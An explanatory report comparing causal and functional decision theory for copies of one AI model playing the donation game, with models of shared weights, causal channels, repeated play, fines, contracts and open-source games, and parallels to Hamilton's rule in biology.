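# When causal and functional decision theory agree about copies of one AI model

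## Copies of one model and two theories of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its rival schools agree about most ordinary choices but disagree about how an agent should act when dealing with a copy of itself. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should pick the act with the best effects, which do not include the choice of a copy in another room. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a newer proposal, the agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside the copy.

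The disagreement between causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory about exact copies is mostly a theoretical puzzle for humans, who rarely meet copies of themselves. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or trained weights, so AI systems may often face the situations described in the thought experiments. Copies of an AI model may also be less isolated than the twins in those thought experiments. They may send each other messages, read each other's work or meet again in a later task, and these are causal links, which matter in CDT too. How much the two theories disagree about such copies therefore depends on how the copies are connected.

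### One set of weights, many instances

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the model makes a pass through the same weights for each token, using what it has already processed, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It then samples the next token from that distribution.

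An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of a model, with its own context (the instructions and text it has received so far) and its own random draws. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance to distinguish it from the hardware, because one server can handle many conversations at once, and a single conversation can move from a machine in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California. Ending one session does not affect the others. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) makes this point when it contrasts a single instance with the parameters, which can be on many machines at the same time.

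Two instances that receive similar inputs tend to choose alike because applying the same weights to nearly the same text usually gives nearly the same probabilities. The match is seldom perfect. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), an exact copy of an AI agent would need the same underlying model, quantization (the numerical precision of the stored weights), surrounding software and prompt. Kundu and colleagues expect an agent to meet such a copy only rarely. Partial similarity is common, though. Many users pick from the same few leading models, and the research that Kundu and colleagues review found similar errors and strategic behaviour even in models from different companies.

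So one instance's choice can be a good guide to another's even though neither has influenced the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard account of such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) retells his example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady fall ill together more often than they would by chance, because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. In the encyclopedia's numbers, each is ill on 17 percent of nights. Both would be ill on about 3 percent of nights if the illnesses were independent, but both are ill on 7 percent.

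Suppose instead that the leading man has a cold and passes it to the leading lady on stage. Their illnesses again go together, but this time his causes hers. Intervening on one of the actors reveals the difference. Keeping him home from the restaurant would not change her risk from the fish, whereas keeping him home when he has a cold would prevent her from catching it.

A *shared-weights common cause* is a single set of trained parameters that produces every instance's output and so makes the outputs correlated. A *causal channel* is any physical route by which one instance's act changes what another instance later does, such as a message or a log of past moves that the other instance reads before it chooses.

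Reichenbach's account also requires that, once the common cause is known, one effect gives no more information about the other. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model, given a certain prompt, cooperates in 90 percent of sessions or in only 10 percent. They initially expect cooperation with probability 0.5. After seeing one session end in cooperation, they should expect it in the next with probability 0.82, although the first session had no effect on the second. Had they known from the start that the rate was 90 percent, the first session would not have changed their forecast, because the random draws in the two sessions are separate. The correlation between copies therefore depends partly on what the forecaster, whether a person or a system, does not yet know about the model.

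### The donation game and the two formulas

A small game is enough to set the theories against each other. In the *donation game*, each of two players either cooperates, which costs the player c and gives the other player b, or defects, which costs nothing and gives nothing. With b greater than c this is a prisoner's dilemma. Take b = 2 and c = 1:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
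| **I cooperate** | I get 1, other gets 1 | I get -1, other gets 2 |
| **I defect** | I get 2, other gets -1 | I get 0, other gets 0 |

Whatever the other player chooses, I score exactly 1 more by defecting. If both players reason this way, they get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. The payoffs assume that each instance cares only about its own score. That assumption is open to question for two sessions of one model, but without it there may be no dilemma.

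CDT and FDT both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use. Both can borrow a device from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as arrows in a graph. His operator *do(X = x)* sets the variable X to the value x, recomputes everything downstream of X and leaves the rest of the graph alone. In the notation of Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, slightly simplified, the value of an act *a* under CDT is

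$$U_{\text{CDT}}(a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid do(\text{Act} = a)) \, u(a, w)$$

Here *w* runs over the possible states of the world, *P* is the agent's probability for each, and *u* is the payoff of doing *a* in that state. In words: choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The formula for FDT differs in one place:

$$U_{\text{FDT}}(a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid do(F = a)) \, u(a, w)$$

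*F* stands for the output of the decision function that the agent computes, given its present beliefs and inputs. Under functional decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of that function wherever anything computes it. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

For two instances of one model, the causal graph has arrows from the shared weights to my act and to the other instance's act. In causal decision theory (CDT), the intervention is on my act and cuts the arrow from the weights to it. The other instance's act doesn't change, because no arrow leads to it from mine. In functional decision theory (FDT), the intervention is further up the graph, at a point from which arrows lead to both acts, so both change.

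FDT imagines changing the result of a computation, which is an abstract object, rather than editing the file of weights. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two ways to intervene on an agent's policy. One changes the physical result of compiling the agent's code on this machine and leaves its twin as it was, while the other changes how that code compiles in every case, and so changes the twin too. They call a graph that represents the second kind of intervention logical-causal, and they interpret FDT as a relative of CDT that uses such graphs.

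In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other does too, and it makes no sense to ask what the second would show if the sum came out differently on the first alone. In their terms, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a calculator's display had been different, a scribe copying it down would have written something else, and both FDT and CDT count that link. Neither theory counts mere coincidence. Two calculators may both happen to be pink, but buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

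FDT therefore keeps every link that CDT recognises and adds others. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet has a general method for finding the added links by observation and experiment, and critics emphasise this gap.

### Identical copies with no contact

In the simplest case, two instances of one model receive exactly the same prompt, which describes the donation game and identifies the other player as an identical copy. Each instance must choose a move, and neither session involves any randomness. The instances exchange no messages and never meet again.

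A CDT agent starts from some probability *p* that the other instance cooperates. Its own act has no effect on *p*, so cooperating is worth 2*p* - 1 and defecting is worth 2*p*. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more for every value of *p*. The copy runs the same calculation, so both instances defect and each earns 0.

An FDT agent never assigns a separate *p*. If the function that both instances compute outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and each gets 1. If it outputs "defect", both defect and each gets 0. The two outcomes in the table where one player exploits the other are impossible, because a single function can't give different outputs for the same input. The agent therefore cooperates, and so does its copy.

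*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a version with larger payoffs, in which two FDT twins earn 7 each and two CDT twins earn 4 each. The FDT agent does not cooperate out of benevolence, since it stops cooperating when it faces a CDT agent, whose choice does not depend on the function the FDT agent computes.

Causal theorists accept the figures of 1 for a pair of cooperators and 0 for a pair of defectors, but deny that comparing them shows FDT is right. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that a player should defect however alike the two players are, and however sure they are of deciding alike, because each would be betrayed or not regardless of what he did. Lewis compares the two acts open to one player while holding the other player's act fixed. On his view, no single player ever has a choice between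 mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a psychological twin as auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of good things but does not bring them about. Functional theorists hold that, between exact copies, one player's act cannot stay fixed while the other's changes.

Lewis's title refers to Newcomb's problem, which started most of this debate. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

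An agent following CDT takes both boxes because its choice can't change whether the money is already there. An agent following FDT takes only one, because the predictor must have computed something like the agent's decision function to foresee its output.

The donation game between copies has the same structure. Defecting means keeping a sure 1, like the visible $1,000. The larger prize of 2 arrives only if the other instance cooperates, so that instance's choice fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Lewis observed that the best way to predict someone's choice is to build a replica, put it in the same predicament and watch, and that a replica's choice can serve this role even if nobody makes a prediction from it. A second instance of a model is a replica in just this sense, and each of the two stands in that relation to the other. Hence his description of the prisoner's dilemma as two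 Newcomb problems side by side. What makes a problem Newcomb-like, in the account of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the worse act goes together with a good state of the world that it does nothing to cause. (Evidential decision theory, or EDT, tells an agent to choose the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen, and so it too cooperates with the twin and takes the single box.)

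Even a poor replica can create a conflict over what is rational. Lewis calculated that when the sure gain is a thousand dollars and the prize is a million, the conflict begins once the agent thinks the replica will match its choice more than 50.05% of the time. In the donation game the sure gain is half the size of the prize, so the agent must expect a much closer match. But two sessions with different prompts and some randomness can still pose the problem.

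### Agreeing on the act

Yudkowsky and Soares show that the two theories agree whenever everything that correlates with an agent's act does so because the act causes it. In that case the two formulas assign the same value to every option. The theories can also assign different values to the options and still rank the same one first. Here, *convergence* means that both theories recommend the same act in a given case, possibly for different reasons.

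Suppose one instance moves first, and a second instance reads that move and is instructed to copy it. A CDT agent moving first cooperates because its move causes the reply, so cooperating brings 1 and defecting brings 0. An FDT agent also cooperates and can take the same causal effect into account, so an observer who saw only the moves could not tell which theory the agent follows. If the two instances instead receive the same prompt and no message passes between them, the CDT agent defects, while the FDT agent still cooperates because both instances share the same decision function. The strength of the causal channel needed for CDT to favour cooperation depends on b and c. The *residual divergence* between the theories is any disagreement that remains after all such channels are counted.

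## How strong the causal link must be

Two running instances will often have some causal contact, but less than if one were instructed always to copy the other. For example, one instance may write its move to a shared log that the other may or may not read before choosing. The model below, derived for this report, assigns a number to each of the two links and shows when causal and functional decision theory disagree.

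### A game with both links

Two instances of one model play the donation game once. The first instance chooses, and its move goes into a log. With probability *k*, the second instance reads the log and copies the move. Otherwise it chooses from its own prompt, and with probability *s* it then runs the same computation as the first instance and so reaches the same output. If it neither copies the move nor runs the same computation, it cooperates with probability *q*, whatever the first instance does.

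The number *k* is the share of sessions in which the second instance both opens the log and follows what it finds there. If it opens the log in half of all sessions and follows it in 60 percent of those, *k* is 0.3.

Suppose the first instance follows CDT, and let *p* be its probability that the shared computation outputs "cooperate". The chance that the second instance cooperates is then

$$k + (1-k)\,[\,sp + (1-s)q\,] \quad \text{if the first instance cooperates,}$$

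$$(1-k)\,[\,sp + (1-s)q\,] \quad \text{if it defects.}$$

The part in square brackets is the same in both lines because a CDT agent holds fixed everything that its act does not cause. Cooperating therefore raises the other agent's chance of cooperating by *k*. This adds *kb* to the CDT agent's expected payoff, while the act of cooperating subtracts *c*, so a CDT agent cooperates when *k* is greater than *c/b*.

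An FDT agent treats itself as setting the output of the shared computation, so *p* is no longer a fixed number. It is 1 if the agent's decision function outputs "cooperate" and 0 if it outputs "defect". The two chances become

$$k + (1-k)\,[\,s + (1-s)q\,] \quad \text{and} \quad (1-k)(1-s)q,$$

and the difference between them is the *total dependence*:

$$t = k + (1-k)s$$

An FDT agent cooperates when *t* is greater than *c/b*. Another way to write *t* is 1 - (1 - *k*)(1 - *s*), the chance that at least one of the links ties the second instance's move to the first's. Adding *k* and *s* would overstate *t* because it would double-count the sessions in which the second instance copies the log but would have made the same move anyway.

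*p* and *q* no longer appear, so neither agent needs to know how cooperative the other instance generally is, only how much that instance's cooperation depends on the agent's current choice.

*s* is therefore different from the rate at which two instances make the same move, and a record of past moves is not enough to estimate it. Two unrelated models that each cooperate in 95 percent of games will agree about 90 percent of the time, but *s* between them is 0. Two copies that both decide to flip a coin will agree only half the time, even though the decision to flip is the same output of the same procedure, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out.

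A match rate is informative if it would hold whichever act the agent chose. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to act as the agent does 90 percent of the time and to do the opposite otherwise. Their game is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff, so cooperating brings an average of 1.8 and defecting 1.2. Cooperating raises the opponent's chance of cooperating from 10 to 90 percent, so *t* is 0.8. A guaranteed match rate *m* gives a dependence of 2*m* - 1, and in this game cooperating has the higher average payoff only if the match rate exceeds 75 percent. Lewis's figure of 50.05 percent for Newcomb's problem comes from the same calculation.

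### Three regions

Since *t* can't be smaller than *k*, a CDT agent never cooperates in this model where an FDT agent would defect. Three outcomes remain. Both agents cooperate if *k* exceeds *c/b*, and both defect if *t* falls short of it. If *c/b* lies between *k* and *t*, only the FDT agent cooperates. With b = 2 and c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and each outcome is easy to produce:

| Strength of the links | t | Gain from cooperating, CDT (kb - c) | Gain from cooperating, FDT (tb - c) | Result |
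|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6, any s | at least 0.6 | 0.2 | at least 0.2 | both cooperate |
| k = 0.3, s = 0.5 | 0.65 | -0.4 | 0.3 | only FDT cooperates |
| k = 0.1, s = 0.2 | 0.28 | -0.8 | -0.44 | both defect |

The bottom row can apply even to instances that share all their weights, if their prompts differ so much that the same computation rarely determines both choices.

If the benefit rises to b = 10 and the cost stays at 1, the threshold drops to 0.1. With k = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the CDT agent gains 2 by cooperating and the FDT agent gains 5.5. The two theories now agree, even though the copies haven't changed, because a 30 percent chance of a causal response is enough to justify a cost of 1 when the possible benefit is 10, but not when it is 2.

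Raising the benefit b from a low level first makes the theories disagree and then makes them agree again. With k = 0.1 and s = 0.2, both agents defect when b is below about 3.6, only the FDT agent cooperates when b is between about 3.6 and 10, and both cooperate when b is above 10. (At exactly 10, the CDT agent is indifferent.) In general, the theories disagree when b is between *c/t* and *c/k*.

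A weak causal link is enough when helping takes little effort and brings a large benefit. Suppose one instance can use 100 tokens to write a note that saves another instance 10,000, and each instance cares only about its own tokens. Then *c/b* is 0.01, and a CDT agent writes the note if doing so raises the chance of a similar favour in return by more than one percentage point.

It is also possible to fix *s* and ask which values of *k* leave the theories apart. Solving *t* > *c/b* for *k* gives the lower limit of the band, and the CDT threshold gives the upper one:

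$$\frac{c/b - s}{1 - s} \;<\; k \;<\; \frac{c}{b}$$

If the expression on the left is negative, or if *s* is 1, the band starts at *k* = 0.

| Match probability s | Only FDT cooperates when b = 2, c = 1 | Only FDT cooperates when b = 10, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 0.05 | k from 0.47 to 0.5 | k from 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 0.2 | k from 0.375 to 0.5 | k from 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.5 or more | k from 0 to 0.5 | k from 0 to 0.1 |

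The band widens as *s* rises until *s* reaches *c/b*. Beyond that point, greater similarity between the copies makes no difference to whether the theories agree, because the upper limit is the amount of contact at which a CDT agent starts to cooperate, and this doesn't depend on *s*. A CDT agent needs as much contact to cooperate with a nearly identical copy as with a moderately similar one.

### The same inequality in biology

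In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene for altruism, meaning behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success by *c* and raises a partner's by *b*. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the actor and the partner. This is the condition derived above, with *r* in place of *k* or *t*. For full siblings *r* is one half, so in a game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1 they are exactly at the threshold.

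Early work often defined *r* as the chance that two relatives share a gene by descent. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, define it more generally as the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the chance that a selfish individual's partner is an altruist. This is a difference between two observed frequencies, so measuring it requires no intervention.

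This puts *r* closest to the quantity that matters in evidential decision theory. Skyrms (2002) derives the rule this way in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*. If animals pair at random, a biologist can calculate a strategy's fitness from each type's frequency in the whole population. If animals tend to meet their own type, the biologist has to use each type's frequency among the partners of animals with that strategy, which is the method of Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory of choice. The result does not depend on what causes the correlation. Skyrms cites Hamilton's remark that altruists might end up together because they are related, recognise one another, or share a gene that gives them the same habitat preference.

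A gene can spread through correlation alone because its frequency depends on who meets whom, and no animal has to choose its type. CDT and FDT are theories for agents who do choose, and they disagree about which correlations count. Philosophers of biology have a related dispute about explanation. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts the critics' point that relatedness, in the most general version of Hamilton's rule, is a statistical association and explains nothing causally by itself. He compares the rule to a state-by-state tally of a US presidential election, which implies the national result without causing it. A causal explanation also has to say why altruists meet altruists, for example because offspring stay near home or because animals recognise their kin, and the reason can affect whether altruism lasts. But Birch notes that Hamilton's notion of *inclusive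 fitness* is fully causal, since it adds up the effects of an individual's behaviour on its own reproduction and on that of others, weighting the latter by relatedness.

Johannes Martens connects this dispute to decision theory. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* compares inclusive fitness with direct fitness, a mathematically equivalent method in which a biologist credits an altruist with the help it receives from its partners. Martens argues, by analogy with CDT, that only inclusive fitness separates the causes of altruism without ambiguity. Direct fitness closely parallels FDT's treatment of copies of a model. An FDT agent that cooperates with no channel in place counts the benefit it expects from the other instance's cooperation. A causal theorist objects to both calculations because they include benefits that the individual's own act does not cause.

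Okasha and Martens show that evolved animals will behave as if each were maximising its own payoff plus *r* times its partner's. They will also behave as if each were maximising a weighted average, which gives weight *r* to the payoff it would get if its partner chose the same act and weight 1 - *r* to the payoff it gets from the partner's actual choice. If *r* is replaced by *s*, this average is what an FDT agent calculates when there is no channel. In the donation game, an agent that cares about its partner can therefore behave exactly like one that regards their choices as linked.

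In other games the two can favor different choices, as one of Skyrms's examples shows. Two clones get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner 1. Clones always meet their own type, so cooperation does better, earning 3 rather than 2. But if each clone adds its partner's payoff to its own, defecting against a cooperator scores 8, while joint cooperation scores 6.

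Biologists have also studied what happens when relatives can respond to each other's behaviour, which is the counterpart of having both *s* and *k*. *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour* already showed in 1985 that Hamilton's rule covers reciprocity as well as kinship. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, model pairs who play the donation game over and over. Each individual prefers either to cooperate or to defect, but in any round there is a probability ρ that it copies its partner's last move instead. If relatedness and responsiveness are the same for both types, cooperators increase when

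$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1 + r\rho}{r + \rho}$$

With no responsiveness this condition reduces to Hamilton's rule, and with no relatedness it becomes *ρb* > *c*, the same form as the CDT condition. Here too, the effects of the two links do not add up. For *r* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, the benefit must be at least 1.44 times the cost, compared with 1.54 times in the one-shot model with s = 0.5 and k = 0.3. Adding the two links would give 1.25. The threshold is lower in the repeated game than in the one-shot model because both partners respond, so a cooperator paired with a defector withholds some of its help.

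### Cutting the channel

An operator can test which link a recommendation to cooperate depends on by cutting the causal channel and seeing whether the recommendation changes. For example, the operator could tell the first instance, before it chooses, that the log will be deleted before the second instance starts, and then delete it. This sets *k* to 0. A CDT agent then gains nothing by cooperating, however large *b* is, so it defects. For an FDT agent, *t* falls to *s*, so it still cooperates if *s* is greater than *c/b*.

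When k = 0.6, b = 2 and c = 1, both agents cooperate. If the operator then deletes the log, the CDT agent stops cooperating. The FDT agent continues if s is 0.7 but stops if s is 0.2. Continued cooperation is therefore evidence that the agent's reason for cooperating was not purely causal, but stopping does not show that the agent follows CDT. Sometimes an FDT agent needs both links to cooperate. With k = 0.3 and s = 0.4, neither link alone reaches the threshold of 0.5, but together they give a *t* of 0.58.

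In a companion test, the operator keeps the channel but removes the shared computation by replacing the second instance with an unrelated system that reads and copies the log just as often. A CDT agent makes the same choice as before, because *k* has not changed. An FDT agent may choose differently. With k = 0.3 and s = 0.5, for example, *t* drops from 0.65 to 0.3, and the agent defects.

Deleting the log physically cuts the link between the act and the other instance. The cut in a CDT calculation comes earlier in the causal chain, between the act and the weights that produced it.

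Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, propose a biological experiment that comes closer to the CDT calculation. The experimenter picks a selfish individual at random, turns it into an altruist, holds its partner fixed and measures the change in its payoff. When costs and benefits simply add, as they do in the donation game, the measured loss equals the statistical cost term in Hamilton's rule. When two altruists produce an extra bonus together, the measured loss usually differs from that term. If the cost is 1, the bonus is 3, relatedness is 0.5 and a fifth of the population are altruists, their formulas give an average loss of 0.7 in the experiment but a gain of 0.2 for the statistical cost term.

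With a bonus of this kind in the model of copies, two instances would achieve more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and *p* and *q* would no longer drop out. Each agent would have to estimate how likely the other was to cooperate anyway, and *c/b* would no longer be the threshold for either theory.

Cutting the channel isolates the effect of the causal link only if *s* stays the same. It may not, because contact can lower *s* by giving the instances different contexts. An instance that values the other's payoff might also keep cooperating even with no link between them.

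The model's largest assumption is *k*, the probability that the second instance copies the move in the log, which the model takes as given. In reality, the second instance also chooses its move. By the time it reads that the first instance cooperated, it already has the benefit, so in a single game it may have no reason to give up *c* in return. An instruction to copy, or the prospect of another round, could give it one. Without such a reason, a CDT agent moving first has no grounds for setting *k* above zero.

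## The view that ordinary incentives are enough

Many game theorists explain cooperation among people by the likelihood that someone who exploits a partner today will meet that partner again, as *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) notes. Those who think ordinary incentives are enough extend this explanation to copies of an AI model. If two copies expect to interact again, the second has its own reason to repay a favour from the first. Copies in contact can also reward, punish and inspect one another, so an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) may cooperate with a copy for the same reasons that it would cooperate with a stranger. It need not consider whether the copy's choice also depends on its own in some non-causal way.

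### Playing again

Suppose two instances play the donation game repeatedly and see each other's past moves. After each round, another follows with probability *d*, the continuation probability. Neither instance knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would have a reason to defect in it.

*Grim trigger* is the policy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for ever. If both instances play it, each earns *b* - *c* in every round. The second round takes place with probability *d*, the third with probability *d*², and so on, so the expected total is

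$$(b-c)(1 + d + d^2 + \dots) = \frac{b-c}{1-d}$$

An instance that defects in the first round gets *b* at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{b-c}{1-d} \ge b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

For b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. At d = 0.9, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each instance and defecting immediately is worth 2. Waiting to defect in a later round does not help, because the instance would face the same comparison then.

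The threat in grim trigger is credible because, once someone has defected, each instance expects the other to keep defecting, so its best reply is to defect too. An instance that has just benefited from a cooperative move has a reason to return it, because defecting would end cooperation in all later rounds.

In the one-shot model, *k* had to exceed the same threshold, *c/b*. *Tit for tat*, a milder policy than grim trigger, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Against a copy that plays it, cooperating once gives up *c* now and brings *b* in the next round if there is one, so *d* has the same role here as *k* had in the one-shot model.

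An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) and is sure that the copy computes the same policy would cooperate at any *d*, since it compares (*b* - *c*)/(1 - *d*) with 0. When *d* is at least *c/b*, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and expects grim trigger from the copy also cooperates, so the two theories recommend the same action.

### Shared weights as evidence

A CDT agent may not be sure that the copy plays grim trigger. Let *p* now be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it always defects. Playing grim trigger against this copy earns (*b* - *c*)/(1 - *d*) if the copy cooperates, and loses *c* in the first round if it does not. Always defecting earns *b* if the copy opens with cooperation and 0 if it does not. Grim trigger is therefore at least as good when

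$$p\,\frac{b-c}{1-d} - (1-p)\,c \;\ge\; p\,b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge \frac{c\,(1-d)}{d\,(b-c)}$$

With b = 2 and c = 1 this simplifies to (1 - *d*)/*d*.

| Continuation probability d | Expected number of rounds | Lowest p when b = 2, c = 1 | Lowest p when b = 10, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

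*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) uses this lowest value of *p* to measure how robust cooperation is to doubt about the other player. An instance must be almost certain that its partner will cooperate when *d* is only just high enough for cooperation to be possible, but a one-in-nine chance is enough when the two expect to play ten rounds.

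In a single round of the donation game, a CDT agent defects whatever it believes about the copy. In the repeated game, its choice depends on *p*. It may use any evidence it has to estimate *p*, and shared weights are excellent evidence.

Suppose a CDT agent is as unsure about the model as the forecaster in the earlier example. It thinks the model plays grim trigger in either 90 or 10 percent of sessions and always defects in the rest. The agent's *p* starts at 0.5, below the 0.67 needed for cooperation at d = 0.6, so it defects. If it first reads the record of one earlier session in which another instance played grim trigger, its *p* rises to 0.82 and it cooperates. The record is informative only because both instances run on the same weights, and the agent can use that information while still following CDT.

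Real models can be regular enough for such inferences. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. With settings that made the outputs fairly deterministic, GPT-4o played grim trigger. It cooperated every time in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and defected every time after any other outcome. After seeing it cooperate in all 50 first rounds, someone who had initially thought every rate of first-round cooperation equally likely would put the probability that it cooperates in another at 98 percent.

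The inference holds only for sessions with a similar prompt. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to maximise its own points, GPT-4o switched to almost always defecting. An instance's estimate of *p* may therefore be badly wrong if it is based on the weights but not on the copy's instructions.

An instance's own inclinations can also be evidence about what a copy will do. Suppose that, while still deliberating, it notices it is 20 percent inclined to play grim trigger, and uses that figure as its estimate of *p*, the probability that a copy with the same weights and prompt will play it. At d = 0.9 the threshold is 0.11, so grim trigger is the better policy. Recognising this strengthens the inclination, which raises *p* further. If the instance starts at 5 percent, the inclination weakens instead, and it settles on defection. A CDT agent can reason this way because it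 is updating its beliefs about the copy and never treats its final choice as fixing the copy's.

The common cause thus helps the two theories agree. In the repeated game, an FDT agent always has at least as much to gain from playing grim trigger as a CDT agent with the same information, because the FDT agent also counts the chance that the copy's policy is the output of its own computation. Evidence that persuades the CDT agent to cooperate is therefore enough to persuade the FDT agent too.

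### Detection, fines and contracts

So far each instance has seen every move. In practice an instance that skimps on its share of a joint task may get away with it. Let *q* now be the chance that a defection comes to light, and suppose that both instances learn of it at once and that there are no false alarms. A defection saves *c*. With probability *q* it also ends cooperation, which would have been worth *d*(*b* - *c*)/(1 - *d*) from the next round on. Defecting does not pay as long as

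$$c\,(1-d) \;\le\; d\,q\,(b-c)$$

For b = 2 and c = 1, *d* must therefore be at least 1/(1 + *q*). If half of all defections are detected, *d* must be at least 0.67, and if only a tenth are, at least 0.91. The lowest values of *p* in the table are also the lowest values of *q*, because in both cases defecting brings a guaranteed saving now and only a chance of losing later cooperation. False alarms would raise the threshold further, since they would end cooperation between instances that had never defected.

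Small changes in such conditions can have large effects. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so third parties can punish it. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from every player to none.

An operator who can't make the instances meet again can impose a fine instead. If the operator fines each detected defection *F*, the expected fine is *qF*, which deters defection when it is at least *c*. With c = 1 and a detection rate of one in ten, the fine must be at least 10. A fine works even in a single encounter. It can also make up a shortfall when the instances expect to meet again. At d = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the threat of losing future cooperation offsets only 0.75 of the 1 saved by defecting, and a fine of 0.5, or 0.25 in expectation, covers the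 rest.

Detection can also come from tests. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that can't spot a harmful trading strategy on a real exchange. It can, however, place copies of the trading agents in simulated exchanges and fine the agents real money if they use the strategy there. An agent that can't tell whether its exchange is real or simulated has to take the fine into account.

A fine has to reduce something the instance cares about, and *d* has to be the chance that the same instance plays again, or at least that a later instance whose payoff it counts as its own will play. If an instance ends after one task and cares only about its own score, its *d* is 0, however often the model runs.

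Other arrangements can also change the incentives. Wolitzky (2022) emphasises in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the scope for cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they know and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study four such arrangements in *CoopEval*: repeated play, a public record of past play that new partners can read, contracts and mediators. They prove that each can sustain mutual cooperation between self-interested players, although repeated play and the public record require a high enough *d*. Their prisoner's dilemma is the running example with 1 added to every payoff.

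Contracts and mediators work even if the players meet only once. Suppose two instances sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. With b = 2 and c = 1, an instance facing a cooperator gets 1 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. An instance facing a defector gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is better in both cases. A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for players who delegate to it, following a plan everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both instances if both delegate, and defects for an instance that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse for an instance than defecting, and it is better if the other instance also delegates.

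### Policies that others can read

Programs also have a causal channel that people mostly lack, because one program can read another before choosing. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that receives the opponent's code and returns a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs in which no player can do better by changing only its own program.

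The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both earn 1 in the donation game. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 0. Even a trivial difference, such as an added comment in the code, makes the test fail, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Copies of one model seem well suited to the test because their weights match exactly, but if the comparison includes the prompt, two instances with different tasks will defect against each other.

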